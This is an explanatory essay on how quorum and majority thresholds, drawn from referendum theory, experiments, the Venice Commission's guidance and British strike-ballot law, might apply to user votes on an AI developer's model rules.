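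An AI developer might get a higher turnout than Facebook did if it asked about one rule in plain language, put the question on everyone's screen and left the vote open for a month. Promising to follow the result would also give people more reason to take part. Nobody knows how much difference these steps would make, but turnout would have to be 100 times Facebook's best to reach 30%. If a developer announces a 30% quorum without first running a trial vote, its promise to follow the result will probably never take effect.

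The developer would also have to say what happens if too few people vote. If its own draft takes effect, users can block it only by meeting the quorum, as at Facebook. If the old rules stay in force, users have more protection, but the developer may be unable to correct a harmful rule until millions of people vote. ArbitrumDAO feared this kind of standstill. A developer that wants the final say regardless of turnout can say so in advance, as Wikimedia's rules did for its board, and call the vote advisory.

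The developer should define "active user" before voting starts, including whether the term covers people who use the model through another company's product. Someone outside the developer should check the count.

A developer would also have to count votes by person, not by usage. Business customers may account for a large part of a model's use, and the developer might be tempted to give their votes more weight. A few large companies could then meet a quorum meant to require millions of people.

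## How do quorums change who votes in a referendum?

Turnout in Facebook's votes was so far below the quorum that nobody needed to organise a boycott. When expected turnout is closer to a turnout quorum, opponents of a change can sometimes defeat it by not voting, even if they would lose by voting.

A turnout quorum can lower turnout and reverse the result of a referendum by giving opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose the quorum is 50% and, of 100 electors, 30 favour a change, 25 oppose it and 45 never vote. If all 55 people with a preference vote, the change passes by 30 votes to 25. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 30% and the change fails, although everyone who voted was in favour.

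If just six opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 49%, below the quorum. To win outright, the opponents would have to find six new voters among the people who never vote, or persuade three supporters to change sides, which is usually harder. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advises against turnout quorums because they give opponents this incentive to stay at home.

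An approval quorum counts only votes in favour, so a boycott makes no difference to it.

| Rule | All 55 vote | Only the 30 supporters vote |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Passes, 30 to 25 | Passes, 30 to 0 |
| Turnout quorum of 50% | Passes, with 55% turnout | Fails, with 30% turnout |
| Approval quorum of 25% | Passes | Passes |
| Approval quorum of 35% | Fails by 5 votes | Fails by 5 votes |

Approval quorums can still lower turnout. If a change needs yes votes from 35% of the electorate and everyone knows that fewer people than that support it, neither side has a reason to vote, because the change will fail anyway. But nobody's vote can backfire the way an opponent's can under a turnout quorum, where a no vote can help the change pass by bringing turnout up to the quorum.

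Boycotts can also fail. Suppose that 40 of 100 electors favour a change, 45 oppose it and the turnout quorum is 35%. The opponents would win if everyone with a preference voted. If they stay at home because they wrongly expect turnout to miss the quorum, turnout is 40% and the change passes by 40 votes to 0. A turnout quorum can therefore let the smaller side win, whether that side supports or opposes the change.

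### What the models assume

In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) model turnout as the result of spending by two parties, one that wants a reform and one that wants the status quo. Each party decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote, without knowing exactly how many supporters it has. People vote if their party's campaign outweighs their personal burden of voting. The table gives a numerical example.

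| Turnout quorum | Status quo party's spending | Reform party's spending | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With no quorum, expected turnout is 50%. A 40% quorum makes the status quo party stop campaigning, and expected turnout falls to 35%. Turnout would therefore be above the quorum only if there were no quorum, which Herrera and Mattozzi call the quorum paradox.

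The 25% quorum instead makes the reform more likely to pass. The status quo party still prefers to save its money and hope for low turnout, but the reform party can often reach 25% alone. In this example the reform passes whenever at least 40% of the population supports it, so it can win with minority support. Under the 40% quorum it needs about 57%.

Herrera and Mattozzi also show that an organiser who wants a certain turnout has to set the quorum at less than half that figure. This is roughly because each party brings half of the voters. If one party stops bringing its voters, expected turnout halves, so a boycott would probably keep turnout below any higher quorum. In the example, the quorum has to be below about 16% to leave the 50% turnout unchanged.

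*How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) models a referendum without parties, in which each person votes if the chance of changing the result is worth the effort. Under a turnout quorum, an opponent's vote may help the change pass by raising turnout to the required level. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) gives an example with nine electors and a quorum of four. If two people vote for a change and one votes against it, the change fails because turnout is too low. If a second opponent votes, the quorum is met and the vote is tied, so the change has a 50% chance of passing on a coin flip.

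Maniquet and Morelli make the best-known case for approval quorums in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (2013). They assume that voting is no burden, so the only reason for someone with a preference to abstain is to stop a vote from reaching its quorum. An approval quorum removes that reason, so everyone with a preference votes, and in a large electorate the result almost always matches what the organiser wanted the rule to achieve.

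Maniquet and Morelli distinguish between wanting enough people to care about the question, which is the usual reason for a turnout quorum, and wanting enough people to support the change. If only 30% of the population has a preference and nearly all of them favour a reform, it has enough support to meet a 25% approval quorum, but too few people care about the question to meet a 50% turnout quorum. Maniquet and Morelli argue that even an organiser who wants enough people to care should use an approval quorum, because strategic abstention makes turnout a bad measure of how many people care.

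Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, find the two types much more alike. In their model, voting is equally burdensome for everyone, and both quorums require the same number of votes. Apart from the case where nobody votes, they find two stable patterns. In one, opponents of the change stay at home, so every vote is in favour and a quorum of 50 votes is the same as a quorum of 50 votes in favour.

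In the other pattern, opponents vote at least some of the time. The two types of quorum can then give slightly different results, but the more important difference is that this pattern occurs in fewer situations under an approval quorum. It disappears when the approval quorum is more than half of the electorate, because opponents' votes can't affect the result. The change passes if it reaches the quorum and fails if it doesn't.

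Vorobyev and colleagues conclude that a turnout quorum is usually at least as good as the alternatives for an organiser who only wants high turnout. But if the goal is voters' welfare, measured as the benefit people get from the result minus the cost of voting, the best choice is often either no quorum or an approval quorum close to half of the electorate.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about why opponents stay at home. If they are afraid of helping the change to pass, only a turnout quorum keeps them away. If they want to save time or campaign money when the change is likely to fail anyway, both types of quorum keep them away. Maniquet and Morelli point out that this second motive is why Herrera and Mattozzi found no substantial difference between the types. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, parties decide how much to spend on a whole group of voters, so the risk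 one person takes by voting hardly matters.

The rest of the disagreement comes from comparing quorums set at the same number of votes. In practice, approval quorums are commonly 25% to 40% of the electorate, while turnout quorums are typically 50%. In the example with 100 electors, the 30 supporters could not meet a 50% approval quorum, but they could meet a 25% one even if opponents boycotted the vote. The finding that the two types are nearly equivalent therefore has little bearing on a choice between 50% turnout and 25% approval.

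### Evidence from real votes

In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (2010), Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães studied all the referendums that EU countries held from 1970 to 2007. They found that turnout quorums increased abstention by more than ten percentage points, while approval quorums had no such effect. But governments don't adopt quorums at random, so countries that have them may have lower turnout for other reasons.

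Oregon introduced a 50% turnout quorum for local property tax measures in 1997. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 of these measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted against them to meet the quorum. Opponents could therefore have defeated these measures by staying at home, though the count doesn't show how many did so on purpose.

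Opponents don't always boycott, even when they could. Kouba and Haman (2021) studied votes on removing mayors in 376 Peruvian municipalities, where the result was valid only if turnout reached 50%. A mayor's supporters could vote against removal or stay at home. Strategic calculation explained much of their choice, but people also relied on past experience and on what happened in nearby places.

The broadest recent study, *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe* (2026), covers 223 national referendums in 37 countries since 1972. Political actors called for a boycott in 61 of them. Boycott calls were much more likely if there was a quorum, and less likely in more established democracies. The study doesn't separate turnout quorums from approval quorums, so it can't show which type makes boycott calls more likely.

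It also examines the reasons boycotters gave. In 13 of the 61 cases, they mainly wanted to keep turnout below the quorum. Others thought the vote was rigged, that the government was using it to gain power, or that it ignored a minority's interests. Removing the quorum would not have addressed those complaints.

### Evidence from laboratory experiments

Experiments can change the quorum while keeping everything else the same. In *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, Hizen (2015) put 78 Japanese students into groups of 13. In each of 20 rounds, students were randomly assigned to one of two sides, one of which was likely to be larger. They knew their own side but not how many people were on it. The quorum varied from 1 to all 13. If turnout met the quorum, winners received 200 yen and losers received nothing. Otherwise, everyone received 100 yen.

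When the quorum was 38% or less, turnout was high on both sides. As the quorum rose, the side that expected to be smaller increasingly stayed away. At a quorum of 54%, its turnout fell to between 10% and 30% in sessions where its expected share was 40%.

Most rounds still met the 54% quorum, because the larger side could usually reach it alone. But 41 of the 48 rounds with a quorum of 69% or more were invalid, compared with 2 of the 72 rounds with lower quorums.

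The experiment probably understates how much opponents of a change can gain by boycotting an actual referendum. Hizen's students received only half of the winners' payment when a vote failed, but a failed referendum gives opponents of a change everything they want. On the other hand, a student in a group of 13 has a good chance of affecting the result. Hizen says that abstention in a large electorate would need strong leadership or reliable expectations about what other people will do.

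Two experiments by Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg compared turnout quorums with approval quorums. In *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (2015), both types lowered turnout and made boycotts much more common, but turnout quorums reduced turnout more. In the 2019 experiment, approval quorums had little effect. One difference was that participants in the 2019 experiment received a small payment just for voting, which stood in for a sense of civic duty.

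The 2019 experiment involved 216 students in Heidelberg, in groups of nine. Students said how much they were willing to pay to vote, and a computer then drew the actual cost at random. A turnout quorum required four votes, and an approval quorum required three votes in favour. A rejection quorum kept the status quo if four people voted against the change, even if five voted for it.

The table shows how likely status quo supporters were to vote.

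| Expected electorate | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for the status quo, 3 for change | 66% | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| 5 for the status quo, 4 for change | 67% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| 4 for the status quo, 5 for change | 46% | 25% | 43% | 61% |
| 3 for the status quo, 6 for change | 31% | 20% | 31% | 43% |

The turnout quorum made status quo supporters much less likely to vote in every case, including when they expected to be in the majority. People who wanted change were usually somewhat more likely to vote, but this made up for the lost votes only when they expected to be a clear majority.

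Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues then calculated how each quorum affected the result. The turnout quorum always made the smaller side more likely to win. When six of nine people wanted change, this quorum increased the status quo's chance of winning from 11% to 22%. When six of nine wanted the status quo, it reduced that chance from 89% to 84%. The approval quorum added about four percentage points to the status quo's chances whatever the majority wanted. The rejection quorum added between 7 and 18 points, because it gave opponents of change a strong reason to vote.

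### Could the threshold depend on the votes so far?

*Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) proposes asking people in stages instead of setting a quorum. It shows that this can produce the correct outcome even if people may abstain at any stage.

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) treats a quorum as a way to infer what people who haven't voted yet would want. Under the paper's rule, the vote ends early if one side's lead is large enough at a daily check. The required lead depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left. With 500 eligible voters, a lead of ten is fairly strong evidence at 15 to 5 but weak evidence at 105 to 95. It is decisive once fewer than ten people are left to vote.

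At the deadline, the required lead falls to zero and the side with more votes wins, whatever the turnout. The quorum in this model determines when a vote may end early, but it never makes a result invalid. The model relies on the assumption that people's preferences don't affect whether or when they vote, which may not hold in an open vote.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the rule on past votes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote online. They set the rule using the earlier half of the votes and applied it to the later half. With an error tolerance of 2%, it would have decided the median vote on day 11 of 28, after about 60% of eventual voters had taken part. Its decision differed from the final majority in 1.7% of cases.

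That accuracy is impressive, but the test left out accounts that never voted, because Bhatt and colleagues set the size of the electorate at 496, the highest turnout in the earlier votes. The voters also couldn't react to the new rule, which didn't exist yet. Under that rule, a small group might hold back its votes until the required lead had almost disappeared. As one remedy, the paper suggests opening the vote to randomly chosen groups in turn, so that the order of voting reveals nothing about people's preferences.

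### Which of these effects would matter for AI rules?

Strategic abstention needs an open vote, a known threshold, and opponents organised enough to act together. The recruited panels that AI developers have used so far don't meet these conditions. If someone who dislikes a proposed rule declines to join, the survey company gives the place to someone else, and the panel is still full.

A developer could recreate the problem inside a panel by setting a quorum for its final vote. If 80% of a 50-member panel had to take part, 11 members could block a decision by leaving. An approval quorum, such as 26 votes in favour, would avoid this because leaving would have the same effect as voting against.

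An open vote among users could meet all three conditions. Suppose a developer with 10 million users sets a turnout quorum of 1%, or 100,000 votes, and the current rules stay in force if turnout is lower. About 60,000 users would vote for a proposed change and 50,000 against it. If a campaign group persuaded just over 10,000 opponents not to vote, turnout would fall below the quorum and the change would fail. If the developer instead required at least 50,000 votes in favour, the change would pass whether or not the opponents voted.

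This makes it hard to choose a good turnout quorum. If the developer sets it far above the likely turnout, as Facebook did, apathy is enough to make the vote fail. If the developer sets it near the likely turnout, a small boycott can make the vote fail. Only a quorum well below the likely turnout is fairly safe from both, but it would rarely have any effect.

An approval quorum would be safer, though it might also lower turnout. Clicking a button takes almost no effort, a condition similar to that in Maniquet and Morelli's model, where approval quorums work well. But users would also have to read the proposal, and few people are likely to feel a civic duty to vote on a chatbot's rules. Those conditions are closer to the 2015 experiment, where approval quorums discouraged voting. Nobody appears to have tested either type of quorum in a vote on AI rules.

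A rejection quorum would bring opponents back into the vote, but it would give organised groups a veto. If 50,000 votes against a change were enough to block it, the opponents in the example could win every time, even against a million supporters.

The developer could make boycotts riskier by hiding the running total until voting closes. Opponents would then have to guess whether their absence would keep turnout below the quorum, and if they guessed wrong, they would have lost their chance to vote against the proposal.

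Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães warn that quorums can also undermine the secret ballot. If opponents are boycotting a vote, anyone who takes part is probably a supporter. An AI developer that records which accounts voted, or an employer that manages its staff's accounts, could then infer how people voted without seeing their answers.

The organised opponent might also be the developer. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, the party that prefers the status quo stops spending money on turnout rather than telling people to abstain. A developer that preferred its existing rules could likewise publicise the vote less. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the resulting low turnout from ordinary apathy unless the developer published how many users had seen the ballot.

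## What thresholds do referendum and strike-ballot laws use?

The main European guidance on referendums recommends having no quorum, except for major constitutional questions. Many countries have one anyway. Britain has none for most public votes but requires 50% turnout in strike ballots. A civil service union exceeded that threshold by less than one percentage point in December 2026.

### The Venice Commission's advice

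In the Council of Europe's revised code on referendums, the Venice Commission advises countries to have neither a turnout quorum nor an approval quorum. Its main objection to turnout quorums is the risk of a boycott.

Suppose a referendum has a 50% turnout quorum, and 48% of electors favour the proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% don't plan to vote. If everyone with a preference votes, turnout is 53% and the proposal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout is 48% and the proposal fails, even though it has almost ten times as many supporters as opponents.

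The Commission adds that opponents who plan not to vote also don't campaign, which is likely to lower turnout among everyone else. It warns of a strong temptation to falsify the turnout figure when opposition is weak. A developer that counted its own users' votes could face the same temptation.

An approval quorum gives opponents less reason to boycott, but the Commission thinks it can make change too difficult. If a proposal wins the vote and still fails, its supporters will feel unfairly denied victory. In 1979, for example, a narrow majority of Scottish voters supported a Scottish assembly, but the law required support from 40% of the electorate. The assembly did not go ahead, and Scotland did not get a parliament for another 20 years.

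The Commission accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for matters of "fundamental constitutional significance". It wants countries to use this exception rarely, for changes such as moving from a parliamentary to a strongly presidential system, or for secession where the constitution allows it. It also accepts multiple majorities in federal and regional states, particularly for constitutional changes.

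### How national rules differ

| Type of rule | Example | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Serbia | A majority of votes |
| Turnout quorum | Italy, for repealing ordinary laws | A majority of votes, and turnout above 50% |
| Approval quorum | Taiwan | A majority of votes, and yes votes from at least 25% of eligible voters |
| Double majority | Switzerland, for constitutional amendments | A majority of voters, and a majority of cantons |

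Serbia abolished its quorum on the Venice Commission's recommendation, shortly before a referendum on constitutional amendments in January 2022. According to the Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*, 60.24% of votes were in favour and turnout was 30.65%. The amendments passed with the support of about 18% of the electorate. With the same votes, they would have failed under Italy's rule or Taiwan's.

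The Commission would have accepted an approval quorum for amendments important enough to meet its exception, so Serbia could have followed the advice and still had a rule that blocked the amendments. The timing is also open to criticism, because the code advises against applying changes to fundamental referendum rules within a year of enacting them, and Serbia used its new law almost immediately. The code's list of fundamental rules doesn't include quorums, but a quorum can decide the result, so the same caution makes sense. A developer that lowered its quorum just before a vote it expected to win would be open to the same criticism.

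Turnout in Italy's June 2025 referendums on labour law and citizenship was well below the 50% quorum, so the existing laws stayed in force regardless of how people voted. In Taiwan's August 2025 referendum, a majority of voters supported restarting a nuclear power plant, but the proposal failed because supporters made up less than a quarter of the electorate.

Italy has no quorum for referendums on constitutional amendments, although the Venice Commission finds a threshold most acceptable for that subject. Italy omits the quorum partly because parliament must already have approved an amendment twice. A referendum to repeal an ordinary law can begin with a petition against parliament's wishes, so Italy requires a quorum for it.

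### Testing public interest before the vote

A common argument for a turnout quorum is that a referendum should be about something many people care about. The Venice Commission prefers to test this with signatures before the vote. It advises countries to require enough signatures to show that a substantial part of the electorate is interested, but not so many that nobody could force a referendum. The requirement should be proportional to the number of registered voters, so that it doesn't become outdated as the electorate grows.

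A signature requirement is harder for opponents to exploit than a turnout quorum, because they wouldn't sign the petition anyway, so staying away gives them no extra power.

Facebook's trigger stayed fixed at 7,000 comments as the site grew. A developer could instead require signatures from a percentage of its users, then let a simple majority decide the vote. At 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a developer with 10 million users would hold a vote after 50,000 signatures. The developer would need to learn from experience how many signatures users can realistically collect.

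The Commission recommends generally banning private payment for collecting petition signatures. It also wants officials to keep checking signatures until they are sure whether there are enough valid ones, rather than relying on a sample, which could contain unusually many or few invalid signatures. A developer would have to check for fake accounts in the same way.

### Strike ballots in Britain

British unions have to hold a ballot before they call a strike. Calling a strike encourages workers to break their contracts, so the employer could normally sue, but the law protects the union if its ballot meets certain requirements. A successful ballot allows the union to strike but doesn't oblige it to.

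The Trade Union Act 2016 added two thresholds to the existing requirement for a majority. At least 50% of the members entitled to vote had to take part. In important public services, at least 40% of all members entitled to vote also had to vote in favour. The UK government's *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016* lists these services as health, education, fire, transport, border security and nuclear decommissioning.

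The table applies both rules to a union with 1,000 members entitled to vote.

| Votes for a strike | Votes against | Turnout | Support among all members | 50% turnout rule | 40% support rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 10 | 49% | 48% | Not met | Met |
| 251 | 249 | 50% | 25.1% | Met | Not met |
| 400 | 100 | 50% | 40% | Met | Met |

In most industries, the union could therefore strike with 251 supporters but not with 480. The 40% rule partly fixed this for important public services, because 251 votes in favour were no longer enough, but 480 still failed if turnout was 49%. Under this rule, a strike needed 80% of the votes when turnout was exactly 50%, but any majority was enough once turnout reached 80%.

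The Conservative government that introduced the thresholds argued that a strike should have clear support from the workforce, especially when it disrupts services the public depends on. Patients and parents have no vote in a ballot of nurses or teachers, and most can't easily go elsewhere. A turnout quorum also makes it harder for a small group of activists to commit thousands of colleagues to a strike.

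The present Labour government calls the 2016 Act's provisions "unnecessary restrictions and red tape". The teaching union NASUWT points out in *Burnham urged to repeal strike ballot threshold* that elections for MPs and councillors have no turnout threshold. It also cites a committee of the United Nations' International Labour Organisation, which has called a requirement for over half of workers to vote "excessive", particularly in large workplaces.

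A strike ballot is more like a referendum than an election, because an election has to fill a seat, while a failed strike ballot leaves things as they are. In Britain, the 1979 referendum in Scotland had an approval quorum, but the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had no quorum of any kind.

A better objection is that for ten years the law required a high turnout while banning the easiest ways to get one. Until August 2026, unions had to hold almost all of these ballots by post. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), ministers accept that this reduced participation.

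### What the 2025 Act changed

The 40% rule ended on 18 February 2026, two months after the *Employment Rights Act 2025* became law. The same changes made a successful strike ballot valid for 12 months instead of six, according to *Employment rights reform takes effect* by the BMA, the British doctors' union. *August's changes to statutory balloting* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Penningtons, says that unions could also use electronic and workplace voting from 25 August.

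The 50% rule is still in force, because the Act repeals it only once a minister makes regulations to that effect. Before doing so, the minister must consider how the new voting methods have affected turnout, or are expected to affect it, and explain this to Parliament. The TUC, the national federation of unions, says the government has not confirmed a date.

NASUWT says the minister could act now based on the expected effect, without a pilot scheme or finished data. The wording of the Act supports this, but ministers have chosen to wait. In early December 2026 the leaders of Unite and Unison, two large unions, asked the business secretary to drop the 50% turnout rule because they feared it would prevent strikes over the next public sector pay awards. The government replied that it would first assess how non-postal voting affected participation, as Mahmood (2026) reports in *Union leaders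 urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule*.

The Act doesn't specify what result would justify repeal. If electronic voting raises turnout, the 50% rule will block fewer strikes, so the government could argue either that the rule is unnecessary or that it does little harm. If turnout stays low, unions will say that the rule still blocks legitimate strikes, while employers can say that the strikes lack support even when voting is easy. Turnout data alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a missing vote means.

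A few votes can decide whether a strike ballot meets a turnout threshold. The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS) announced on 3 December 2026 that turnout in its ballot of civil servants across 135 employers was 50.66%, with 74% of voters in favour of a strike. About 37% of eligible members therefore supported a strike, which would not have met a 40% support rule.

About 13% of those members voted against the strike. If 6% of these opponents had not voted, turnout would have fallen below 50% and the union would have lost its national mandate.

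PCS's *Ballot results December 2026* (2026) also gives figures for each employer, which show that spoiled votes count towards turnout but not towards the majority. At the conciliation service ACAS, for example, 357 of 634 members took part, including four whose votes were invalid. In small groups, a single vote can change the turnout percentage a lot. At the Attorney General's Office, two of the four members voted, so turnout was exactly 50%, and it would have been 25% if one of them had not voted. A developer that required a minimum turnout in every country would have a similar problem wherever it had few users.

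### Which reasons apply to AI model rules?

None of these laws sets a size for a recruited panel. The Venice Commission left citizens' assemblies out of its code because it treats them as a separate part of democracy. The reasons for referendum and strike thresholds are therefore relevant mainly to an open vote among users.

The Commission's exception for constitutional questions covers decisions that reshape a political system. Most model rules are easier to change. If users vote for a rule on how a model discusses political controversies and the rule works badly, the developer can propose another version a few months later. The exception is a much better fit for rules about the process itself, such as who may vote and who may amend the text, because a small group that won control of those rules could shut everyone else out of later votes.

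Double majorities protect the smaller members of a federation, which may have joined only because they had such guarantees. A developer's users in different countries have no such agreement. Requiring majorities in several countries could still stop one large national group from writing the rules for everyone, but it would also let a small country more easily block a change that most users want.

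The argument about public services seems relevant to model rules, which also affect people who can't vote, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with the model. A higher threshold helps these people only if they are better off when the vote fails. Patients usually benefit when a strike ballot fails, at least in the short term, because their appointments go ahead. But existing model rules may treat job applicants unfairly, in which case a higher threshold would make it harder for sympathetic users to change those rules. Giving applicants a vote, or consulting them separately, would address the problem more directly.

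A mandate from a strike ballot can also expire, which is a useful idea for votes on AI behaviour. Several of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions about AI change quickly, and models change too. A developer could treat the result of a user vote as valid for a year and then ask again.

Respect for existing law is the hardest reason for a quorum to apply to votes on AI behaviour. In a democracy, a referendum that misses its quorum normally leaves in place a law that elected representatives passed. The Venice Commission sees referendums as a complement to representative democracy, so it is reasonable to make a petition's organisers show wide support before they overturn parliament's work. If a vote on model rules misses its quorum, users keep a text written by company staff whom they did not elect. The developer may have good reasons to keep that text, such as having tested how the model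 behaves under it, but it can't claim that the public has already approved it.

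## How large a majority should a rule need?

A vote on model rules needs a majority threshold even if it has no quorum. Simple majority has the strongest general case when people choose between two options, because any higher threshold favours the status quo. That is hard to defend when the developer wrote the status quo text. Anthropic's exercise instead required agreement across opinion groups, but it set the required level based on the length of the company's own constitution.

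### The case for simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for deciding between two options that meets four particular conditions. Goodin and List (2004) call these conditions appealing in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*. A two-thirds rule meets three of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every possible set of votes gives a result, which may be a tie | Met |
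| Anonymity | It makes no difference who cast which vote | Met |
| Neutrality | If everyone switched sides, the result would switch too | Not met |
| Positive responsiveness | If a proposal is tied or winning and someone moves towards it, it wins | Met |

The proof is short. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, because swapping everyone's votes would leave the numbers as they were. Positive responsiveness then gives the win to whichever side gains one more vote.

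A two-thirds rule isn't neutral between passing a proposal and rejecting it. A proposal with 60 votes in favour and 40 against fails, and it would still fail if every voter switched sides. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that such a rule still treats every voter identically, so the dispute is about whether the two options deserve equal treatment.

A developer could restore neutrality by requiring 60% for either option and calling any other result a tie. But at 55 to 45, one changed vote would leave the tie in place, so this rule isn't positively responsive. Someone, probably the developer, would also have to break the tie.

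Simple majority also gives people their way most often, under certain assumptions. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed this result, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Suppose five people will vote on many future rules, and each is as likely to support a rule as to oppose it, whatever the others think. A person gets their way if a rule they support passes or a rule they oppose fails.

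| Votes needed, out of 5 | Chance that a given person gets their way |
|---|---|
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 53% |

Under unanimity, someone who votes no always gets their way, but someone who votes yes gets it only one time in 16, because the other four must also vote yes.

This argument treats adopting a bad rule and missing a good one as equally harmful. If a rule harmed each opponent twice as much as it benefited each supporter, a two-thirds threshold would maximise total benefit, because it would take two supporters' gains to offset one opponent's loss. The harm may be that much larger than the benefit for a rule that lets a model report users to the police, but hardly for one about the length of its answers.

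People's opinions also aren't independent. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) finds that simple majority is the best rule in many situations, judged before people know what they will want. But when preferences are correlated, another rule is sometimes better for everyone.

### The case for more than a majority

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a particular kind of decision without knowing which of those decisions will go against them. This person expects to lose something whenever others make a decision against their interests. Those losses shrink as the required share of votes rises, and they vanish under unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them.

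Reaching agreement has its own cost, which rises with the required share. It rises very steeply near unanimity because anyone whose consent is essential can hold out for a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock also count the loss when people fail to reach good agreements. The best threshold has the lowest total cost, as in this invented example.

| Required share | Expected cost of unwanted decisions | Expected cost of reaching agreement | Total |
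|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| 80% | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a threshold of one half has no special status, and different subjects call for different thresholds. They would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away a person's established rights. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before changing how someone may use a plot of land. A developer could similarly require a larger majority for a rule on disclosing private conversations than for a rule on tone.

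The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. Online voting makes it easy to cast a vote, but it doesn't make a million users agree. The choice of majority should also account for the harm done by existing rules. If they treat a job applicant unfairly, for example, that applicant loses every time a correction fails to pass.

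The model is more useful for thinking about a threshold than for calculating one. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, questions whether the model identifies a single best majority, since some cost curves produce several. A developer also has no obvious way to measure either cost.

One well-known argument supports a specific threshold of 64%. It concerns votes with more than two options, where simple majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen, for example, when three equal camps rank three versions of a rule on political questions.

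| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decline to answer | Present both sides | Give an opinion |
| B | Present both sides | Give an opinion | Decline to answer |
| C | Give an opinion | Decline to answer | Present both sides |

Two thirds of voters would rather an AI decline to answer than present both sides, two thirds would rather it present both sides than give an opinion, and two thirds would rather it give an opinion than decline. So whichever of these rules is in force, a two-thirds majority wants to replace it with another.

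Simple majority still satisfies five standard conditions for a wider range of preferences than essentially any other voting rule (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008, *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*). It also can't produce cycles if everyone's preferences fit on a single scale, such as how cautious a model should be, and each person likes a version less the further it is from their ideal. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

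When voters judge texts on several scales at once, every text may lose to some other under simple majority rule. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. In the simplest case, each voter prefers the text closest to their own ideal, and the ideals are spread around a common centre, as in a bell curve, with no separate camps. The exact limit is 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, for any number of scales.

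The three camps above violate the second assumption. Two thirds of people prefer some other version to each one, so a 64% rule wouldn't stop the cycle. Where the assumptions hold, a 64% rule makes at least one text stable. It may also make many others stable, including a developer's draft that most people dislike, as long as no single alternative can win 64% support against it.

### Supermajorities and the status quo

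In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes a general case against supermajorities. She argues that a democracy should presume its citizens' judgments to be of equal merit, and that weighing those judgments unequally is an affront to citizens' dignity. Under a two-thirds rule, everyone has one vote, but it takes two votes in favour to outweigh one against.

One of her examples is the 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new voting system, which a citizens' assembly of 160 people had proposed. The government required 60% of votes across the province and a majority in 60% of the electoral districts. The proposal won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the vote.

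Defenders of supermajority rules usually say the rules keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg replies to the last point that a veto is just as available to a powerful minority as to a vulnerable one. American senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, against civil rights laws. A vulnerable group may also be too small to use the veto. Under a two-thirds threshold, if 10% of voters have a disability, they can't stop a rule that makes a model harder for them to use unless more than another 23% of voters join them.

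A higher threshold can even take influence away from a small group. Suppose two camps each have 40% of the votes and a third has 20%. Any two camps can pass a rule by simple majority, so the smallest is as useful an ally as either of the others. If a rule needs 70%, the two large camps are the only pair that can pass it, and they have no reason to offer the third anything.

Schwartzberg prefers more precise tools than a supermajority. In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long, 2024), she suggests giving a specific minority a veto over decisions that affect its basic interests, such as an Indigenous group's water rights. Under AI rules, disabled users could veto changes to accessibility. To keep rules stable, she would use delays or require several majorities in succession.

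Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that these devices also favour the status quo. They do, but a majority that stays together can outlast a delay, whereas under a 60% threshold a minority of just over 40% can block a change indefinitely.

### When the developer wrote the status quo

When a vote falls short of a required supermajority, as when it falls short of a quorum, the company staff's text usually stays in force. If 60% of voters want to replace a rule and the threshold is two thirds, the staff's version stays in force with the support of 40%.

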